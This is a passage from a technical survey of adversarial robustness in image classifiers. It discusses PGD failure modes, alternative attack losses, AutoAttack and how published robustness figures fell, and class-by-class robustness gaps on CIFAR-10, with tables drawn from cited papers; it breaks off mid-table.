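PGD can also fail because its steps are the wrong size. An example from July 2026 is so plain that it is useful to see in numbers. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions from records of network traffic. They had rescaled every feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In an earlier study PGD had come out weaker than FGSM, which should not happen, and reviewers had asked why. They therefore ran ten-step PGD with five step sizes and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30:

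| Attack | Step size | Furthest reach in ten steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | full budget | | 71.3% |
| PGD-10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD-10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD-10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD-10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

Rajhans and Khawarev blame repeated clipping at small budgets and regard the effect as peculiar to data normalised in this way. The third column suggests a simpler explanation. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, not the 0.30 they state, so at larger budgets PGD never reaches the limit of the budget, which FGSM reaches in one step. PGD overtakes FGSM once the total distance it can move exceeds the largest budget. This explanation doesn't depend on the data being tabular, and the same settings would fail on images. Their remedy, a step size that grows with the budget, is sound.

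Extra steps do not always make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on four robust networks. The loss usually levelled off early, below the level reached by an attack that adjusts its step size. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that no point with a higher loss exists.

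In August 2026 Durgule looked at such curves directly, recording every step of PGD-20 on 3,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures (small greyscale images of clothing) for each of three copies of a small network. One copy had ordinary training and failed on every test picture under attack. The other two had adversarial training with different budgets:

| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.02% | 84.43% |
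| Accuracy under PGD-20, budget 0.1 | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Accuracy under PGD-20, budget 0.2 | 8.35% | 68.24% |

The average loss at the end of the attack was nearly the same for the two adversarially trained networks, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the sixty-point gap in the bottom row and concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness. The conclusion may well be right, but the comparison does not support it, because the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks are about equally accurate.

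Durgule also measured how well the directions of successive gradients agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. A gradient that changes direction so sharply after one step is a poor guide for an attack. The network trained at 0.2 may still be as robust as it looks, but partial gradient masking would also produce a figure as low as 0.198, and Durgule ran no attack other than PGD that could have shown which explanation is right.

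### A gradient that vanishes

Even with well-chosen steps, PGD on the cross-entropy loss can stall when the network is very confident. The reason follows from the formula for the loss. For a picture with true class y,

L = −z(y) + ln Σ exp(z(k))

The derivative of the second term with respect to the score z(i) is exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(k)), which is the softmax probability p(i). The first term contributes −1 if i is the true class and nothing otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is therefore the probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is

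∇L = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i), with the sum over all wrong classes i

If p(y) is close to 1, every other p(i) is close to 0, and so are all the coefficients in this formula. The cat from the first section, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, had probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035, which give coefficients of −0.29, 0.26 and 0.035. Multiplying all three scores by 10 doesn't change the predicted class, because their order stays the same, but the largest coefficient shrinks to about 0.00005. Multiplying them by 200 gives coefficients of around 10⁻⁸⁷ or less.

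PGD under the infinity norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient is a problem only if the computer rounds it to zero. The 32-bit numbers in which networks usually compute cannot represent 10⁻⁸⁷, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. A designer can therefore make a network look robust to this attack by multiplying its scores by a large constant. Training can have the same effect unintentionally, as it did in defensive distillation.

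Croce and Hein tested a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), and found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD had almost no effect. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

### A loss that does not match the goal

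The attacker wants the model to misclassify the picture, and maximising cross-entropy loss only approximates that goal. In the first section, a picture with a loss of 0.92 was still classified as a cat, while one with a loss of 0.84 was not. An attack that maximises the loss may produce the first picture instead of the second.

Carlini and Wagner had compared alternatives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They looked for functions that fall to zero or below exactly when a targeted attack has succeeded, and tried seven candidates. The most effective used the scores directly and ignored the probabilities. Its untargeted form is the margin loss:

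margin loss = (highest score among the wrong classes) − z(y)

The margin loss is the strongest rival class's score minus the true class's score, so it is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer. Its gradient combines the gradients of those two scores with coefficients of 1 and −1, however confident the network is.

The margin loss also has a weakness, because the strongest rival class can change as the input changes. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Suppose that moving right brings class 1's score closer to the true class's score but never above it within the budget, while moving left brings class 2's score above it. If the attack starts on the right, class 1 is the strongest rival, so the attack moves to the right-hand edge and fails. It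 succeeds only if it starts on the left. With random starts, one run succeeds half the time and two runs succeed 75% of the time.

Gowal and colleagues instead run PGD once for each wrong class t, using the loss z(t) − z(y). In the example, the run aimed at class 2 goes left from any start, so two runs always succeed. They proved that when the scores are linear in the picture across the permitted range, one run per wrong class always finds an adversarial example if one exists. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, PGD on the margin loss with two starts found 96.16% of the adversarial examples, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable. This is a drawback because good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes.

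The proof does not cover real networks, which are not linear, but adversarially trained ones are fairly close to linear around their input images. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20-step PGD with ten starts left 45.21% accuracy. A tuned version with 1,000 steps and 180 starts left 44.51%, and targeted restarts with the same amount of computation left 44.05%. For TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy, and targeted restarts left 53.07%. On MNIST, where the network was less linear, ordinary PGD with many random starts was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for targeted restarts.

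The choice of attack can also change which model looks more robust. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet models, one of which had extra denoising blocks. That model looked stronger under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under targeted restarts.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Although the margin loss does not vanish when the network is confident, it still grows and shrinks with the scores, and Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here as well. They proposed dividing the margin by another difference between scores. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss is

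DLR = −(z(y) − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it either, because the top and bottom are both differences between scores. For the cat, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)), or −1/3. With scores of 20, 10 and −10, it is −10/30, which is the same. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the answer is right and positive when it is wrong.

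A targeted version uses z(y) − z(t) as the numerator, where t is the target class. It also replaces the third-highest score in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without that change, a target that ranked third would make the numerator and denominator equal, and the loss would be stuck at −1.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for robustness in the infinity norm. Under the best fixed-step version of PGD, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Switching to their automatic step size lowered these averages to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%, respectively. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered average accuracy more than changing the step-size rule did. The margin and DLR losses did about equally well on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to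 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

No single loss gives the strongest attack on every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss most reliable on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models. Switching from cross-entropy to one of the other two losses during a run gave a stronger attack than either loss alone, typically by about one percentage point.

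### How AutoAttack works

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences, in which they observed that other researchers quickly show most published defences to be incorrect. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines got their robustness figures wrong, and they blamed the need to tune each attack by hand. In 2020 they introduced AutoAttack, which the user does not have to tune.

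Its core is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first step is 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. Each move also keeps part of the previous one, which smooths the path. At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so it explores widely at first and refines later. It halves the step size if either of these holds:

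- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving its step size, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. On the 43 networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which a constant step of 2ε worked best.

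AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and a target. It also runs against nine targets.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It may query the network 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

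A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. The attacks are deliberately different, so that a defence that stops one is unlikely to stop them all.

### How far the published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for the other it gave one 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The table compares the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with four other CIFAR-10 defences, by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). All figures are accuracies in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

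| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

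On the network in the first row, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and the black-box attack does worse, as expected when gradients are informative. On the defence by Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did much better than both versions of Auto-PGD, and FAB found no adversarial examples. In the two rows between Atzmon and Xiao, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone would have overstated robust accuracy by more than 40 points. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any of the 49 models, while the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points behind.

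Accuracies for adversarially trained networks mostly fell by two to five points. The 2017 claim therefore holds up fairly well for the networks it was based on, but poorly for many others. The ranking of the defences also changed. Wang and Zhang's defence had a claimed accuracy 20 points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but ended up 17 points below it. These figures are all averages over the classes, and the overstatement may differ between classes.

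One MNIST result indicates how much AutoAttack itself misses. The most robust MNIST network had a certified lower limit of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so AutoAttack missed at most 0.64% of the images. Few networks allow such a check, and for most the gap between the certified limit and the accuracy under attack is far wider. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and did not present it as conclusive.

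### A defence that misleads AutoAttack

AutoAttack soon became the usual test, and RobustBench, the public ranking, adopted it as its standard. However, a defence can exploit the weaknesses of a fixed test, by design or by accident. Yu, Feng and colleagues reported such a case in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, published in March 2026.

The defences they studied give the network a second, dummy version of every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty scores. Training steers attacked cat images towards "dummy cat". If that class gets the highest score, the system converts it back to "cat". An attack that only pushes the true class's score below that of its strongest rival will usually raise the "dummy cat" score, because training has made that the easiest way to succeed. The attack then meets its objective, but the system still answers correctly. This is another case of a loss that does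 not match the attack's goal, and all four attacks in AutoAttack have this fault.

A successful attack has to raise another class's score above those of both "cat" and "dummy cat". Yu and colleagues therefore combine two cross-entropy losses, one for each of these two classes, and give more weight to the loss for whichever class currently scores higher. They also divide all scores by the gap between the top two, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, one such defence had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 32.01% under the new attack with 100 steps, and to 29.52% under a targeted version with 1,000 steps. A chart in the same paper instead gives 56.80% and 26.42% for this defence, a similar drop.

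The size of the error depended on the underlying training method. Yu and colleagues also attacked two dummy-class defences built on other forms of adversarial training. Measured robustness fell from 57.18% under AutoAttack to 31.32% under the new attack for one, and from 50.18% to 39.83% for the other. This last defence had looked the weakest of the three by seven points under AutoAttack, but it was the strongest by more than eight under the new attack.

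## The first class-by-class measurements under PGD, 2020 and 2021

Most robustness figures published up to 2020 were averages over all classes. Around that time, several research groups independently broke PGD results down by class. They worked mainly with adversarially trained networks, whose measured robustness had held up best under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, two groups found that the most and least robust classes were about 50 points apart.

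### Robust accuracy for ten classes

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and the other with PGD adversarial training. They attacked both with PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class.

The paper gives slightly different figures in different places. The abstract gives a robust accuracy of 67% for cars, while an appendix table covering all ten classes implies 65.7%. The error rate on clean cat pictures is 32.8% in the main text and 34.8% in the appendix. The figures below are percentages from the appendix table, with the last two columns calculated from it by subtraction.

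| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Right when clean, wrong under PGD-20 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 34.4 | 59.2 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 57.7 |
| Plane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 33.2 | 55.1 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 37.2 | 53.0 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 38.9 | 48.5 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 33.6 |
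| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 31.6 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 53.9 | 25.3 |
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 17.3 |
| Average | 5.8 | 16.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |

The class gap is 48.4 points, far too large to be due to chance with 1,000 test images per class. All four vehicle classes are more robust than all six animal classes.

Xu and colleagues found similar results in other settings. A wider network had 70.7% robust accuracy on cars and 22.8% on cats. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy was 61.2% for the digit 1 and 26.3% for the digit 8. They also tried randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the picture and provides certificates of robustness. Error rates were again high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships. The certificates do not depend on an attack, so a failure of PGD cannot fully explain the poor results for cats.

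### Standard error and boundary error

A network can get an attacked picture wrong for two reasons, and Xu and colleagues separated them for each class:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

Standard error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The fourth column of the table shows the boundary error measured with PGD-20. Xu and colleagues went on to propose a training method that treats the two errors separately.

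Cats have 28.7 points more standard error than cars and 19.7 points more boundary error. About three fifths of the gap between the two classes therefore comes from images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Deer have 14 points less standard error than cats but the highest boundary error of any class. This fits the exception that Croce and colleagues noticed for deer across many robust models.

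Dividing boundary error by clean accuracy gives the attack success rate, which is 73% for cats, 68% for deer and 30% for cars. Cats are still the weakest class on this measure, but deer are nearly as weak.

Standard error is also much easier to measure, because it needs no attack. The measured boundary error is too low by the share of pictures that PGD misses. The only uncertainty in the 28.7 points therefore comes from chance, while a stronger attack could raise or lower the 19.7 points.

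### Equal figures from a saturated attack

The network with ordinary training misclassified every picture under PGD-20, so its robust error was 100% in all ten classes and its class gap was zero. The attack was too strong to reveal any differences in robustness between the classes, so the zero gap is not evidence that the network was equally robust in all of them.

Suppose a change of 0.5/255 is enough to make an undefended network misclassify any cat picture, while every car picture needs a change of 2/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 gives 0% robust accuracy for both classes, even though cars need a change four times as large. An attack with a budget of 1/255 gives 0% for cats and 100% for cars.

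Benz and colleagues report a result that fits this. Their attack lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7%, a level typical of ordinary training, to 59.5%. The attack had not saturated, and accuracy differed between classes, with cats again the weakest.

Saturation also undermines one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. They report that adversarial training lowered the error under PGD by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 points for cats, and conclude that it helps the hard classes less. But both classes started at 100% error, so these reductions are just their robust accuracies after training. How much robustness each class gained depends on how far its images were from the decision boundary before adversarial training, and an attack that succeeds on every image can't measure that distance.

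### The two-Gaussian model

Adversarial training lowers average clean accuracy, and Xu and colleagues asked whether the wider class gap was just a by-product of this. They studied the question in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each example is a list of d numbers. Every number is drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

- For class +1, the mean is η and the standard deviation is Kσ, with K greater than 1.
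- For class −1, the mean is −η and the standard deviation is σ.

Class +1 is the hard class because its examples are more spread out. The classifier is linear and predicts +1 when w · x + b is positive and −1 otherwise.

All d numbers are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal weights, with or without an attacker. Only the constant b, which sets the position of the boundary, can differ between the two cases. The worst attack within the infinity norm moves every number by ε towards the other class. If ε is smaller than η, the best robust classifier is therefore the best ordinary classifier for two classes centred at η − ε and −(η − ε).

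Xu and colleagues proved that the boundary of the robust classifier lies closer to the hard class. As a result, its clean error is higher on the hard class and lower on the easy class than that of the ordinary classifier. A worked example with one number per example, η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.5 gives these figures:

| | Best ordinary classifier | Best robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary | −0.34 | −0.08 |
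| Clean error, easy class | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Clean error, hard class | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Average clean error | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Error under attack, easy class | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| Error under attack, hard class | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Average error under attack | 15.1% | 14.6% |

The average clean error hardly changes, but the gap in clean error between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points because the easy class is tightly packed. When the attacker brings the two classes closer together, the dense middle of the easy class comes near the boundary. A small shift in the boundary then changes the classification of many of its examples, but of fewer examples in the spread-out hard class. Moving the boundary towards the hard class therefore prevents more errors than it causes, so a classifier that minimises average error shifts the boundary that way.

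The model is proof that robust training can widen a class gap without a large loss of average accuracy. It does not prove that this is what happened on CIFAR-10, where the real network behaved differently in two respects. Every class lost some clean accuracy, whereas the easy class in the model gains it. The robust accuracy of cats rose from 0% to 17.3%, whereas the hard class in the model becomes less robust.

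Xu and colleagues dealt with the first difference by adding many weak features whose means are smaller than ε. An attacker can reverse these features, so the robust classifier does not use them. Without them, clean error rises in both classes, and rises more in the hard one.

The result also depends on the assumption that one class is more spread out. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, call the model a toy example. They analysed linear classifiers for two Gaussian classes with arbitrary centres and an arbitrary shared spread. If the classes are equally common, robustness generally reduces accuracy on both, and their formulas give both the same error. The errors differ only if one class is more common than the other.

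That gap can be large. In one of their examples, the common class is about seven times as frequent as the rare one. Even without an attack, the robust classifier gets half of the rare class wrong, while the ordinary classifier gets almost everything right. But CIFAR-10 is balanced, so unequal class sizes cannot explain its gap.

A linear model with two classes is also limited to shifting or turning one flat boundary, while a neural network can bend its boundary differently around each class. And two classes are too few to represent cats being close to dogs but far from trucks.

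### The same weak classes in different networks

Benz and colleagues looked for the source of the differences by varying everything except the data. They wrote their plan for a 2020 workshop on pre-registered research before running most of the experiments, so they could not choose the comparisons after seeing the results. They used six datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and networks ranging from a few layers to very deep.

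For each network they listed how far every class's accuracy lay above or below the network's average. They then compared these profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two profiles have the same shape and 0 if they are unrelated. The figures are for clean accuracy:

| Dataset | Similarity between networks |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.64 (two small networks) |
| SVHN | about 0.84 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | above 0.93 for every pair |
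| CIFAR-100 | above 0.83 for every pair |
| ImageNet | above 0.88 for every pair |

The low figure for MNIST is to be expected, because networks get nearly every digit right and the profiles therefore consist of tiny differences that a few pictures can change. On CIFAR-10, the similarity stayed above 0.97 when the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) was changed. Five ImageNet networks with PGD adversarial training resembled one another even more closely than ordinary networks did, with similarities above 0.92.

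Benz and colleagues concluded that the differences come from the dataset. They suggested that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies in CIFAR-10, and networks often confused the two, about equally in each direction. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 families, such as people and reptiles. A network confused classes within the people family much more often than it confused people with reptiles.

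High similarity between profiles is good evidence that the *ranking* of classes depends mostly on the data, but cosine similarity doesn't measure the *size* of the gap between classes. Two profiles with the same shape have a similarity of exactly 1 even if the deviations in one are three times as large. Benz and colleagues found a large difference in size. On clean pictures, the weakest class was about 9 points below average in a ResNet-56 with ordinary training and about 30 points below in one with adversarial training.

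### Six datasets and a change of measure

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on six datasets. They measured the spread of class accuracies by the class gap and by the class variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%, for example, give a variance of (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67. One of the six datasets, STL-10, has ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10.

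| Dataset | Variance, ordinary training, clean | Variance, adversarial training, attacked | Gap, ordinary training, clean | Gap, adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 | 2.71 | 0.98 | 6.00 |
| SVHN | 2.78 | 110.25 | 5.47 | 37.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.75 | 284.43 | 10.80 | 52.80 |
| STL-10 | 151.98 | 250.06 | 36.13 | 51.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 115.62 | 212.82 | 30.00 | 44.00 |
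| ImageNet | 501.70 | 637.21 | 68.00 | 78.00 |

Tian and colleagues emphasise that the variance on CIFAR-10 is 28 times as large with adversarial training as without it, though their own figures give about 26. On STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it is less than twice as large. The large multiples all come from datasets on which ordinary networks are nearly perfect. If every class is above 88%, the class accuracies can't differ much, so the starting variance is tiny and even a small increase gives a large multiple. The ImageNet test was somewhat different because Tian and colleagues trained that network on FGSM images and used a much smaller budget of 0.007.

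The comparison also changes both the training method and the test pictures, since the model with ordinary training is tested on clean pictures and the one with adversarial training on attacked ones. Some of the increase in the gap between classes would appear even if training had no effect on it, because an attack causes more errors in some classes than in others.

The ten-class table of Xu and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two changes for CIFAR-10. These are the class variances calculated from it, with the class gaps in brackets:

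| | Clean pictures | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.6 (9.5 points) | 0 (0 points) |
| Adversarial training | 84.9 (28.7 points) | 243.4 (48.4 points) |

Tian and colleagues in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right, where the variance is 32 times as large and the gap five times. The fair comparison is within the column for clean pictures, where adversarial training multiplies the variance by about 11 and the gap by 3. Comparing within the other column would also keep the measure fixed, but it isn't useful here because the zeros come from the saturated attack.

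Adversarial training therefore widens the class gap on CIFAR-10, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Xu and colleagues go too far when they say in their abstract that the disparity does not exist in ordinary networks on clean images, since their own ordinary network misclassified 11.3% of cats and only 1.8% of cars.

In relative terms, adversarial training hurt cats no more than cars. It multiplied the clean error by 3.1 for cats and 3.4 for cars, and the average clean error by 2.8. The wider network shows the same pattern, with factors of 2.5 for cats and 2.6 for cars. This looks much like the by-product that Xu and colleagues wanted to rule out. If training roughly triples every class's error, the class that started with the most errors has the largest increase in percentage points. The two-Gaussian model shows that a special bias against hard classes is possible, but it isn't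 needed to explain these clean-accuracy figures.

### Whether the data or the training causes the gap

Later work has mostly supported the idea that a class is weak when the dataset contains similar classes. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained robust classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes at a time. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five when the other four classes were animals, and the highest when the other four were not. The cat pictures were the same both times, so the pictures alone cannot explain the low accuracy.

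Lee and colleagues also paired birds with deer, then horses, then trucks, each further from birds than the last. The further away the other class was, the better the network did on birds and the smaller the gap became. They extended the two-Gaussian model in the same way and proved that moving the centres apart reduces both the hard class's error and the gap.

Xu and colleagues had attributed a class's difficulty to the spread within it. In robust CIFAR-10 networks, Lee and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes but had no visible relation to its spread. This evidence is weaker than the five-class experiment because it rests on ten classes and the distances come from a trained network, so a short distance may partly reflect the network's difficulty in telling two classes apart.

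The spread of a class's features may still matter without an attack. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) studies ImageNet, where clean accuracy differs greatly between classes even with balanced data, and finds that the network's internal features vary more for hard classes than for easy ones.

However, features shared by several classes are useful for robust classification, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). Networks relied on them increasingly during adversarial training until robustness peaked, then shifted towards features specific to one class as they began to overfit. The two findings can both be true, because a shared feature such as fur is good evidence that a picture does not show a truck, even under attack, but does little to separate a cat from a dog.

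Training also affects the gap, and the clearest evidence comes from changing the training budget while keeping the data and the test the same. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and tested them all with FGSM at 16/255, twice the usual budget. Robust accuracies for four classes and the average over all ten were:

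| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

A larger training budget raised average accuracy by 12 points and accuracy on ships by 28, while accuracy on cats and on deer each fell by about 4. The two-Gaussian model predicts this kind of trade-off, and Ma and colleagues treat the theorem by Xu and colleagues as a special case of their own.

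Their results under PGD-20 are harder to interpret. The class variance also rose, from 7 to 154, but the network with the smallest training budget had an average accuracy of only 3.3%. The attack succeeded on nearly every picture for that network, so its classes could hardly differ, which accounts for part of the increase. The FGSM test does not have this problem, although FGSM is a weak attack. *CFA* (2023) likewise concludes that strong attacks during training can harm the classes with low clean accuracy. It adds that the worst class's robustness fluctuates considerably from one pass through the training data to the next, so a paper's worst-class figure depends partly on when training stopped.

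Benz and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving more weight in the loss to classes with below-average accuracy. Under attack, the weakest class, cats, went from more than 30 points below average to about 15 below. But cats gained only about 7 points of robust accuracy, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. More than half of the improvement relative to the average came from the other classes getting worse.

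Whether more robust networks have larger class gaps depends on how one measures them. Croce and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the class accuracies by their average and found that this ratio fell as average robustness rose. *GF-Score*, which uses certified scores instead of accuracy under attack, found that the absolute difference between the best and worst class tended to grow. Both trends can occur together. If the average rises from 40% to 60% and the standard deviation from 16 to 18 points, the absolute spread grows while the ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.30. Croce and colleagues also found that some training methods, including MART, gave a noticeably larger ratio than others with about the same average robustness.

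*GF-Score* reports that cats were the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 models it covers, and concludes that vulnerability is a property of the data and not of the training. That conclusion is too strong, because all 17 models had some form of training for robustness, and a shared effect of that training would look just as consistent. The evidence better supports the view that the data, especially similarities between classes, largely determine which classes are weak, while the training strongly influences how far behind they fall.

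## The same models under five attacks, 2021

Nearly every set of class-by-class figures published by 2021 came from a single attack, usually PGD, so it could not show how much a class's rank depends on the attack. Tian and colleagues made that comparison in their paper measuring six datasets. They attacked each of four robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in five ways and reported the accuracy of every class under each attack, which gives twenty rankings of the same ten classes.

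The classifiers were wide residual networks of the same size with different kinds of adversarial training. One followed Mądry and colleagues and another followed TRADES. The third used MART, which gives extra weight to pictures that the network misclassifies during training. The fourth added hypersphere embedding, which fixes the length of the network's internal feature vectors. The budget was 0.031, or about 8/255. The attacks were:

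- FGSM, from a random start.
- PGD-20, from a random start with steps of 0.003.
- A margin-loss attack, which makes up to 1,000 updates per round and uses five rounds to tune the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small.
- A transfer attack, which runs PGD-20 on an undefended network of the same design and tries the resulting pictures on the robust one.
- A query-based attack, which sees only the network's outputs. At each step it tries 300 random changes around a central one and moves the centre towards the most damaging ones.

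These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the network with the training of Mądry and colleagues (the Mądry model):

| Class | Transfer | FGSM | Query-based | Margin loss | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 87.7 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 71.6 |
| Truck | 86.4 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| Plane | 84.5 | 73.7 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 63.8 |
| Ship | 87.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Horse | 82.9 | 72.5 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
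| Frog | 86.3 | 73.9 | 53.7 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| Bird | 71.0 | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Dog | 69.2 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| Deer | 78.9 | 54.2 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 36.7 |
| Cat | 68.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 25.3 |
| Average | 80.2 | 65.5 | 56.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Class gap | 19.4 | 39.7 | 46.3 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

And these are the figures for the TRADES model:

| Class | Transfer | FGSM | Query-based | Margin loss | PGD-20 |
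|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 92.3 | 85.9 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 80.6 |
| Truck | 86.8 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Plane | 87.7 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Ship | 90.8 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
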